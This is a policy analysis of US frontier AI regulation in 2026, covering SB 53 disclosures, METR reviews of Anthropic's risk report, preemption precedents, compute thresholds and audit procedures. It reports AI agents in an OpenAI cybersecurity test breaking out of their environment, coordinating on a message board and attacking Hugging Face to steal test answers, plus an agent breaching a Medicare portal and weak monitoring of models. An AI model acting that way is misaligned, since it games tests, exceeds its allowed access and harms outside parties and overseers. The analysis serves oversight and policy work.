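Nearly every proposal to regulate frontier developers includes disclosure, whether or not it would preempt state law. If disclosure does little to prevent a catastrophe, a federal disclosure standard is too little to get in exchange for broad preemption, but a state would also lose little if Congress preempted only its disclosure law. Nobody can measure disclosure's effect on catastrophic risk directly, because catastrophes are too rare to count before and after a law takes effect. The evidence from 2026 covers intermediate steps, such as what companies publish and whether anyone notices what they leave out.

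### How publication could make models safer

A published safety plan gives a state something to enforce. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The threat of a fine matters only if the framework contains commitments specific enough to break, someone notices when the company breaks one, and the fine is large enough to be worth avoiding. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's main duties begin. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since a company can be fined for skipping a test only if it promised to run it.

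Disclosure can also inform the government, which knows much less than developers about what their models can do. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, argues that mandatory incident reports narrow this gap because companies might otherwise keep serious events quiet. It adds that real incidents can settle disagreements about risk. Incident reporting works only if the legal definition of an incident covers the events that matter and the officials who receive the reports can understand and act on them. According to a Brookings analysis, courts will probably use SB 53's catastrophic risk standard to judge developers' conduct, though usually only after harm has occurred.

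Outside researchers could find mistakes a company missed, provided they can see its evidence as well as its conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers could form their own view of the risk and tell rigorous evaluators from overly friendly ones.

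Disclosure might also help companies copy each other's good practices. Cotra reports that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a rival is socially and legally difficult. But she says these documents usually lack the detail another company would need to reproduce a method. The other company must also want to match the practice, and publication could just as easily show it how little its rivals are doing.

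### What companies published under SB 53

xAI (2025) dated its framework December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that the document complied with the law. An essay in Lawfare had named xAI as the kind of company the law would force to be more open. The law's effect on xAI is hard to isolate, though, because the company had already published a risk management framework in August 2025, before California passed SB 53.

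The current version (xAI, 2026), in effect since June 30, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to evaluations before any public release. It will release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", but the section on how it decides gives no numbers and mentions risk tiers without describing them. Many of the other measures are optional. For example, xAI "may" limit a model's full functions to trusted users or shut down a system during an incident.

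California could check whether xAI had carried out its yearly assessment, but it would struggle to prove that xAI had released a model with unacceptable risks, because the framework leaves that judgment to xAI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted before the bill passed that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. The state's emergency office justifies mandatory reporting by citing gaps in developers' voluntary reporting, but a law without such standards can leave similar gaps.

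Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far more detailed, though it is not a framework. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) runs to about 60 pages. Anthropic divides its argument into numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the argument might be wrong. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can therefore dispute a specific claim.

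Anthropic also used the report to disclose its own failures. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz's review of the report lists further lapses, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored. SB 53 doesn't specifically require companies to publish such lapses. Anthropic's disclosure led to a headline about bioweapon filters, while xAI's general language gives journalists little to write about. Companies therefore have a reason to publish less, and only a rule on minimum content would remove it.

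In late 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use across the twelve would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could have improved by copying the others.

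*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average was 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, and much of the index covers topics, such as training data, that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Neither study can show what SB 53 changed, but they suggest that voluntary publication was not steadily improving.

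### Two allegations against OpenAI

Published frameworks have let outsiders accuse a company of breaking its promises. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for additional safeguards on a model with such strong hacking abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework.

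The group made a second allegation in September, over OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had broken a commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether the assessments are public.

Public documents helped an outside group find possible violations by OpenAI, but California is not known to have sued or fined the company over either allegation, and there is no sign yet that the state will act on them. If a company can defend itself by calling its own framework ambiguous, the February dispute gives other developers a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

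### METR's access to unpublished evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared some of Anthropic's public claims with the company's internal evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers read the internal version of the August report but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

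The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

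A careful reader of the public report would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. SB 53 allows redactions for security and trade secrets. But if companies withhold the least flattering evidence, even for good reasons, the public record will tend to make them look safer than they are.

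Outside review can also improve what a company publishes. In February, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of the updated review. However, Anthropic had chosen to invite this criticism.

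Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no right to veto publication of their risk analysis. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November, was also based on extensive access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

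In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see this doubt, but they can't examine most of the evidence on how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

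All of this access was voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI, whose public framework gives outsiders the least to examine, did not take part.

### What a reporting law would have revealed about OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its models a cybersecurity test, and they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that the models were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days later, according to KQED.

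The public learned nothing about the hack through SB 53's incident reporting rule. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency office, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It became public because OpenAI disclosed it. Fortune reported that OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference in early August. METR published an outside investigation later that month.

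The hack caused no known injury, so it did not meet SB 53's test for a loss of control. The best argument for coverage probably relies on the clause about models that deceive their developer, since the agents coordinated without human involvement, but that clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the hack was reportable under any of the three state laws.

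| Rule | Does it cover the hack? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | 15 days | California's emergency office |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, from 2027 | Unclear | 72 hours | State agencies |
| June draft | Probably, as a failure of safeguards | 15 days | CAISI |
| July FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

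OpenAI's own June blueprint might have missed the hack as well, because the models were still in testing.

A report could not have stopped this attack, because Hugging Face ended it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, but an early report could have warned other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But California keeps these reports confidential and exempts them from its public records law, so a warning would have reached other companies only if officials passed it on. The public would have had to wait for the emergency office's annual report to the legislature and governor, which starts in 2027 and summarizes incidents anonymously.

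OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that companies would volunteer such incidents without a law, because Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and OpenAI could not be sure of keeping its role secret. OpenAI disclosed nine more misalignment incidents in late September (Last Week in AI, 2026), but at least one disclosure came late. An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Under the July bill's 72-hour rule, a federal official might have known months earlier, if OpenAI had recognized the breach and it counted as a loss of control. Australia would still have depended on that official to pass the news on.

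### Disclosure rules for mines and restaurants

Researchers have measured the effects of disclosure in industries where accidents are common enough to count. One of the clearest results comes from American mines. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public on a government website, so the law only put them where investors were more likely to see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these mines with mines whose owners did not have to report. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9%.

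The best-known result on disclosure, from restaurant hygiene grading, has not held up. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined this with better data and found the same decline in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, which made the later decline look like an effect of grading.

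The mine study is good evidence that companies will act more safely when the right audience sees their record. But government inspectors wrote the citations, whereas under SB 53 the companies describe themselves. Pollution reporting is a closer comparison, because American factories have to report their own toxic releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) found that government air monitors did not always confirm the large reductions that factories reported. There is no equivalent of an air monitor for catastrophic AI risk. The mine study also measured frequent injuries, which a company can reduce without lowering its risk of a rare disaster.

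### A first step or a substitute

The main defense of SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better laws later. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets companies choose their own safety methods while the government learns which ones work. The report recommends that California go beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for recursive self-improvement.

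Critics worry that a disclosure law satisfies the demand for regulation without making anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in choosing the narrower law. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and that requirement might have covered the Hugging Face hack.

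California's disclosure law, SB 53, does not appear to have displaced the stronger SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the choice in 2025 was between a disclosure law and no law. Ten months after that signing, Illinois added mandatory audits to much the same text. By August 2026, even OpenAI wanted California to extend SB 53.

That sequence fits the view of disclosure as a first step, but SB 53's disclosures were only partly responsible for it. OpenAI made its request in response to the hack, which the law did not require anyone to report. State legislators could then respond because no federal law stopped them. If Congress had set a disclosure standard that states could not exceed, California could still have learned from the hack but could not have tightened its reporting rule.

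### What audits add

An auditor can see unredacted records and check whether a company did what it said. In the September dispute over the Astra models, for example, an auditor could establish whether OpenAI had done the missing assessments without publishing them or had never done them. The difference matters a great deal for safety, but the public can't tell which happened.

A compliance audit would do less about xAI, whose framework requires so little that an auditor would probably find few violations. An IVO would have to judge whether xAI's safeguards are good enough. The closest example so far is METR's October review, which found a weakness that the public report had obscured. But the review came about three months after the period it assessed, so a similar one could come too late to prevent harm from a new model.

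Cotra doubts that evaluators are ready to audit loss-of-control risk. Companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could test, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence. If she is right, a pass-or-fail audit could give false assurance. A better rule would require auditors to publish their evidence and methods, and would let the regulator, rather than the company, decide what they must redact.

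## Whether a federal standard would go out of date while states are barred from acting

Disclosure and audit rules that suit the AI models of 2026 may not suit those of 2029. Critics of preemption fear that Congress will set a ceiling, leave it alone, and keep the states from going further as the risks grow. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI is changing quickly, so rules written now will miss some later dangers.
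2. Congress seldom revises its technology laws.
3. States have acted sooner and can amend their laws more easily.
4. A federal ceiling could therefore still be in force, unchanged, when the country needs stronger rules.

Events in 2026 support the claim about speed. SB 53 was about seven months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and California officials said the law did not require anyone to report the attack. Representative Trahan revised the July FRONTIER Act after only four months to add recursive self-improvement to the risks it covers.

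The states have also acted faster so far, passing three frontier laws in ten months while Congress has passed none. Bullock warns that because state laws have been so much easier to pass, the June draft could lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. The groups behind Demand Progress' letter likewise objected to freezing state law for three years just when the technology was moving fastest.

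The claim that Congress acts slowly has less support as a general rule, since Congress quickly passed a bill in response to Vermont's food labeling law. But food companies wanted that bill, and AI developers who already had a single federal standard would have little reason to ask Congress to tighten it.

### Can a federal agency keep the rules current?

The main reply is that an agency can update its rules without waiting for Congress. Bullock opposes broad preemption but considers rulemaking one of the June draft's great strengths. He thinks Illinois has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity to run a complex program for out-of-state technology companies. New York's financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but he doubts it could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

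The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has several provisions for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary for AI Security would review the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks at least once a year. An organization applying for an IVO license would have to explain how its tests would keep pace with changes in AI development, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if new technology made the organization's methods obsolete.

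This is a good answer for technical tests, which a legislature would be bad at writing, but a weaker one for provisions that Congress would set in the statute itself. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow". For example, the Under Secretary could decide what an incident report must contain but could not add a new kind of incident to the list. States could not add one either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new incident reporting duties on developers.

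An agency may also choose not to act. The bill requires a yearly review but lets the Under Secretary decide whether any change is necessary. It doesn't prevent an Under Secretary who doubts the risks from relaxing the minimum requirements.

States' limited capacity is a good reason to create a federal program, but it doesn't justify barring states from supplementing it. States need expertise to run an audit program, but much less to shorten a reporting deadline or add a type of reportable incident.

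### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In October 1998 Congress barred states and localities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access, and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), Congress extended this moratorium eight times before making it permanent in February 2016.

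Some of the extensions updated the law. By 2004, several states were taxing DSL, a fast connection over telephone lines, on the theory that it was a telecommunications service and not internet access. That year's extension brought DSL under the moratorium but left out internet telephone calls. Congress settled the DSL question six years after the original act. An AI law could raise many such questions, and six years would be a long time to wait for answers.

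Other extensions changed little besides the date, so a sunset can force Congress to vote without making it reconsider the policy. Congress passed five such extensions in 2014 and 2015, one for only 11 days, and put at least four of them in spending bills.

The moratorium also lapsed on November 1, 2003, as Maguire and Noto (2005) recorded in *Internet Taxation*, giving states their power back for 13 months. The amendment dates in the U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) show that Congress did not renew it until December 3, 2004. But when Congress brought DSL under the moratorium, it temporarily protected only the taxes that states had imposed before the lapse, which left out any state that began taxing DSL during those months. Legislators considering an AI law during a similar gap would have to expect that Congress might override it as soon as the gap closed.

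This precedent is a strong reason not to assume that temporary preemption will end, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen to a law that also regulates companies. The tax moratorium created no federal duties that might become too weak, and extending it let members of Congress vote against a tax on their constituents' internet bills. In both respects it resembles the 2025 AI moratorium more than the 2026 bills.

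### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Credit reporting is a closer comparison because Congress combined preemption with duties on companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 originally displaced only state laws inconsistent with it, so states could mostly set stricter rules. In 1996 Congress barred states from going further on a list of subjects and set those bars to expire in 2004, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

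If Congress had done nothing, states could have passed stronger laws on those subjects from January 2004. A new state law would have had to protect consumers better than the federal one and declare that it was meant to supplement federal law (Welborn, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2003). Before the deadline, Congress made the existing ceilings permanent and preempted further state laws, particularly on identity theft.

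Congress also strengthened the federal law. Consumers gained free annual credit reports, fraud alerts, and a way to block false information resulting from identity theft. Businesses had to shorten the card numbers on printed receipts. In each case Congress preempted similar state rules. In effect, it made a new trade, giving more federal protection in exchange for wider and permanent preemption.

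This is the best evidence that a sunset can give leverage to people who want stronger rules. The industry had a reason to accept the new protections because states would otherwise regain their power at the deadline. That doesn't prove the deadline produced the protections, since identity theft might have led Congress to act anyway. The leverage worked only once, because the 2003 act had no new expiration date.

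The later history counts partly against the obsolescence argument. By 2025 the list of preempted subjects included security freezes, which Welborn's 2003 account did not mention, so Congress kept revising the law after making preemption permanent. But states still couldn't be sure what they were allowed to do. In 2022 the bureau interpreted the ceilings narrowly and thought states could regulate how credit reports treat medical debt, rent and arrest records. In 2025 it rejected that view and said the act displaced state laws across broad areas of credit reporting.

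Neither interpretation was binding, and the bureau acknowledges that courts have the final word. The dispute was partly over the phrase "with respect to", which the bureau treated as a limit in 2022 and as broad language in 2025. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase in its preemption clause. A state might therefore have to decide whether to respond to a new AI risk without knowing whether the clause allowed it to.

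### California's clean air waiver

The Clean Air Act solves the problem differently. It generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but allows California to apply for a waiver. Judge Beryl Howell, in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, described how this works in a September 2026 opinion. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can then refuse a waiver only on one of three grounds:

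- California's determination was arbitrary;
- the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions";
- the standards conflict with certain federal requirements for vehicle rules.

Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of standards. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's rules. California's regulators estimated that the states following its standards accounted for about 40% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

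California's waiver from federal preemption helped keep federal law up to date. The first federal emission standards borrowed largely from California's. In 1988 California required new cars to have onboard systems that diagnose emission problems, two years before Congress required them nationwide. This record also weakens the claim that states lack the means to regulate a complex industry. But California had started its statewide work on vehicle pollution in 1957, a decade before Congress preempted other states, and no state has comparable experience with frontier AI.

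For decades the waivers were fairly secure. The EPA granted more than 100 and refused only one in full. Then in February 2025 it reclassified three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress, which can repeal agency rules by a simple majority in the Senate. Congress repealed all three that June, including the one that let California end sales of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035.

The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026 and two in July. California sued over the first four, and Judge Howell ruled for the state on September 2, finding that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully. The waivers stated that they were not rules. The administration appealed (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). By November the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the repeals (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask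 appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*), but a separate challenge to the 2025 repeals was still pending.

An AI waiver might be less secure from the start. The officials deciding whether to grant it could belong to an administration that had already sued states over their AI laws, and overturning a refusal in court might take years. A waiver would also give developers less uniformity than the two-standard system seems to offer, because they would probably apply a strict California rule on testing or training to the model they sell everywhere.

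### Ways to keep a federal law current

The proposals and precedents offer six devices against obsolescence.

| Device | How it helps | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | States regain power on a set date | Congress extends preemption without review or makes it permanent |
| Floor | States can add stricter rules at any time | States don't act, or a later Congress adds a ceiling |
| One-to-one scope | States can respond to dangers outside the federal law | The new danger falls within a subject the federal law covers |
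| Delayed preemption | State laws stay in force until federal rules operate | The federal rules go out of date after they begin operating |
| State waivers | A state can test stricter rules | Federal officials refuse the waiver or Congress revokes it |
| Agency power to raise requirements | Rules can change without a new statute | The agency doesn't use the power, or the outdated provision is outside it |

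These devices differ most in what happens if the federal government does nothing. A sunset restores the states' power unless Congress votes to extend preemption. Delayed preemption leaves state laws in force until the agency finishes its work. Under a waiver, a state has to wait for a federal official to act. Under agency rulemaking, the old federal rule stays in place until someone changes it. Since the worry is that Congress and the agency will be slow, sunsets and delayed preemption are more valuable because they still work when that happens.

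By that measure a floor is the best protection, because states can respond to a new danger without anyone's permission. Congress can still add ceilings to a floor later, as it did with credit reporting. A floor also doesn't give developers the uniform rules they want from the trade, so it is a solution mainly for people who would reject a ceiling anyway.

A sunset clause is a compromise between the two positions, but its effect depends on whether the federal duties expire along with preemption. If Congress deadlocked when preemption expired under Ball's 2025 bill, companies would keep their federal duties and states could add to them. Under the June draft, the federal duties would expire too, so the public would depend on whatever state laws were ready to take effect. To prevent automatic extensions, the statute could also require an independent report on the state of the technology before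 the deadline, although Congress could ignore it.

One-to-one scope prevents Congress from blocking state laws on subjects it hasn't considered, but gives no protection when the federal rule on a covered subject becomes too weak. For example, a federal copy of SB 53's incident reporting rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

Delayed preemption is the easiest option to justify, since developers would still get a single set of rules once the federal replacement was in place. It would also give them a reason to help the agency finish its work, which matters because ARI expects the July bill's market for private assessors to take years to set up. But a delay deals only with the transition. It would also require someone to certify that the federal rules were working, and an administration that wanted preemption could do so too early.

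Congress could combine some of these devices. For instance, if the Under Secretary missed a yearly review, states could regain their power over that subject until the review was complete. Inaction would then hurt developers as well as the public. This arrangement would not help if the agency completed its reviews on time but always decided that nothing needed to change.

### A threshold that can only rise

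A more specific problem with the July FRONTIER Act is that the Under Secretary could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it.

The bill's instructions for setting the threshold conflict. The Under Secretary would have to set it at the level that best covers the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the bill authorizes only an increase, and the review it requires every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. A lawyer could argue that the duty to choose the best level implies a power to lower it, but the sponsors' summary mentions only increases, which makes that argument hard to win.

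How soon this would matter depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates and puts the gain in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, at severalfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard historical estimate of about threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023.

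Suppose a model needs C operations to reach a dangerous capability today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer could reach the same capability with C/g^t operations. That number falls to the threshold of 10^26 operations when t = log(C/10^26) / log(g).

A model that needs 10^27 operations is at ten times the threshold. If progress cuts the operations needed to a third each year, a developer could match that model with about 3.3 × 10^26 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two. A few weeks later, a model below the threshold could have the same capability. By the second two-yearly review, four years after the start, matching the original model would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but couldn't lower the threshold in response.

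| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^26 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 months |

The lowest rate comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which holds data and model size fixed. It probably understates progress on the largest models, because the same researchers found that new algorithms help more as computing power grows. The two highest rates are the ends of MIRI's own range for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's analysis includes post-training, which is further work on a model after pre-training, and measures how little computing power developers need to match capabilities that others have already reached. That is the relevant measure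 here, but the wide range shows that the rate is very uncertain. Even at the lowest rate, developers could match this model's capability with computing power below the threshold within five years, and the July bill's preemption has no end date.

A developer could also get below the threshold by distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The bill counts the operations used for the original training run and for later modifications, but doesn't mention those the larger model used to produce the outputs. The bill's emergency orders extend to models distilled from a restricted one, but its definition of a frontier model has no similar rule.

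A new company that stayed below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer. It would not have to produce transparency or incident reports, and the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill's emergency power against its model unless an order against another model already covered it. A company that had previously trained a model above that threshold would still be a frontier developer, but its transparency and incident reporting duties would not extend to a model below the threshold.

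States could fill only part of this gap. The bill would stop them from requiring incident reports about AI models of any size. They would have a better chance of requiring safety plans or audits for smaller models, because the bill bars state rules on those subjects only where they concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk from a frontier model. A developer would reply that the preemption clause refers to "an AI model" and that Congress would have written "frontier model" if it had meant only those. Until a court decided, a state could not be sure that its law was enforceable.

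There is a reasonable case for allowing the threshold to be raised. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and some of those models will be far behind the most advanced ones. Software defenses may also improve, so a model that is dangerous in 2026 might be less so in 2029. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe because better models exist.

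The simplest fix would be to let the Under Secretary "adjust" the threshold instead of only increasing it. Congress could also start at 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposed. That would keep the threshold useful for about two more years if progress is threefold a year, but it would cover more harmless models. A test based on what a model can do would stay current longer than either number, though developers would have to evaluate a model before they knew whether the law applied to it.

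SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold, so efficiency gains will weaken it too. California's legislature can lower the threshold, but under the July bill, doing so would not restore the state's power to require incident reports.

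## Who would administer and enforce a national standard

A federal agency can keep its rules current only if it has the staff, money and legal power to do so. The June draft would give most of the work to CAISI, which has a tenth of the budget proposed in the draft. The July bill would give that work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office does not yet exist.

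### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

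The center has no permanent head. One director lost the job in April within days of starting. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director has run the center since then. Other staff have also left. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

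It is also unclear who is in charge. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told ABC News that political pressure could change or mute the center's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

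CAISI has almost no legal power over developers. It cannot make a company submit a model, and it cannot fine anyone. The president's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority either, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can't supply that power. The auditors that companies have promised to hire by December 31 will also depend on a pledge.

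In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

### The two proposed administrators

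| | CAISI now | CAISI under the June draft | Under Secretary in the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Acting | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Chosen by the Commerce Secretary |
| Money | $10 million a year | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | No amount authorized; fees for registration only |
| Power over developers | None | Licenses IVOs and sets rules for assessments | Licenses IVOs and sets minimum requirements for frameworks |
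| Duration | No end date | Three years | Permanent |

The June draft would take CAISI out of NIST and make it what Bullock describes as a quasi-regulatory agency. The draft would authorize $100 million, but Congress could provide less in a later budget. CAISI could also charge IVOs and large developers for the cost of its work and spend that money without another vote by Congress. It could pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The draft would also remove a limit of 15 on such hires at NIST.

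One clause in the draft could undermine enforcement. It bars any government from regulating a company using information that the company gives CAISI under the center's list of duties. Those duties include reviewing audit results and referring violations for enforcement, so a developer could argue that CAISI may not act on the report the developer must file after an audit. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the audits, but the sponsors could easily have limited the clause to information that companies volunteer.

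The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't mention CAISI. Congress would have to fund the Under Secretary's office separately, or the Commerce Secretary could move CAISI's staff into it. The bill grants no special hiring powers, and its registration fees could cover only the cost of registration.

The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. That would fill the job faster, but senators could not ask the nominee at a confirmation hearing whether they intended to use the office's powers. The bill sets no fixed term, so a Secretary could presumably dismiss an Under Secretary they considered too strict or too lenient.

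### An assessment from start to finish

Under the July bill, only very large developers need an IVO. The process has seven steps:

1. An organization applies for a license with a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would get problems corrected. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer chooses a licensed IVO and hires it.
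3. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO must report any significant limit on what it could see.
4. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections.
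6. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion. It also publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO delivered its report on June 1, the developer would have to respond by June 15, the IVO would give its opinion by June 22, and the public would see the redacted report by July 1.

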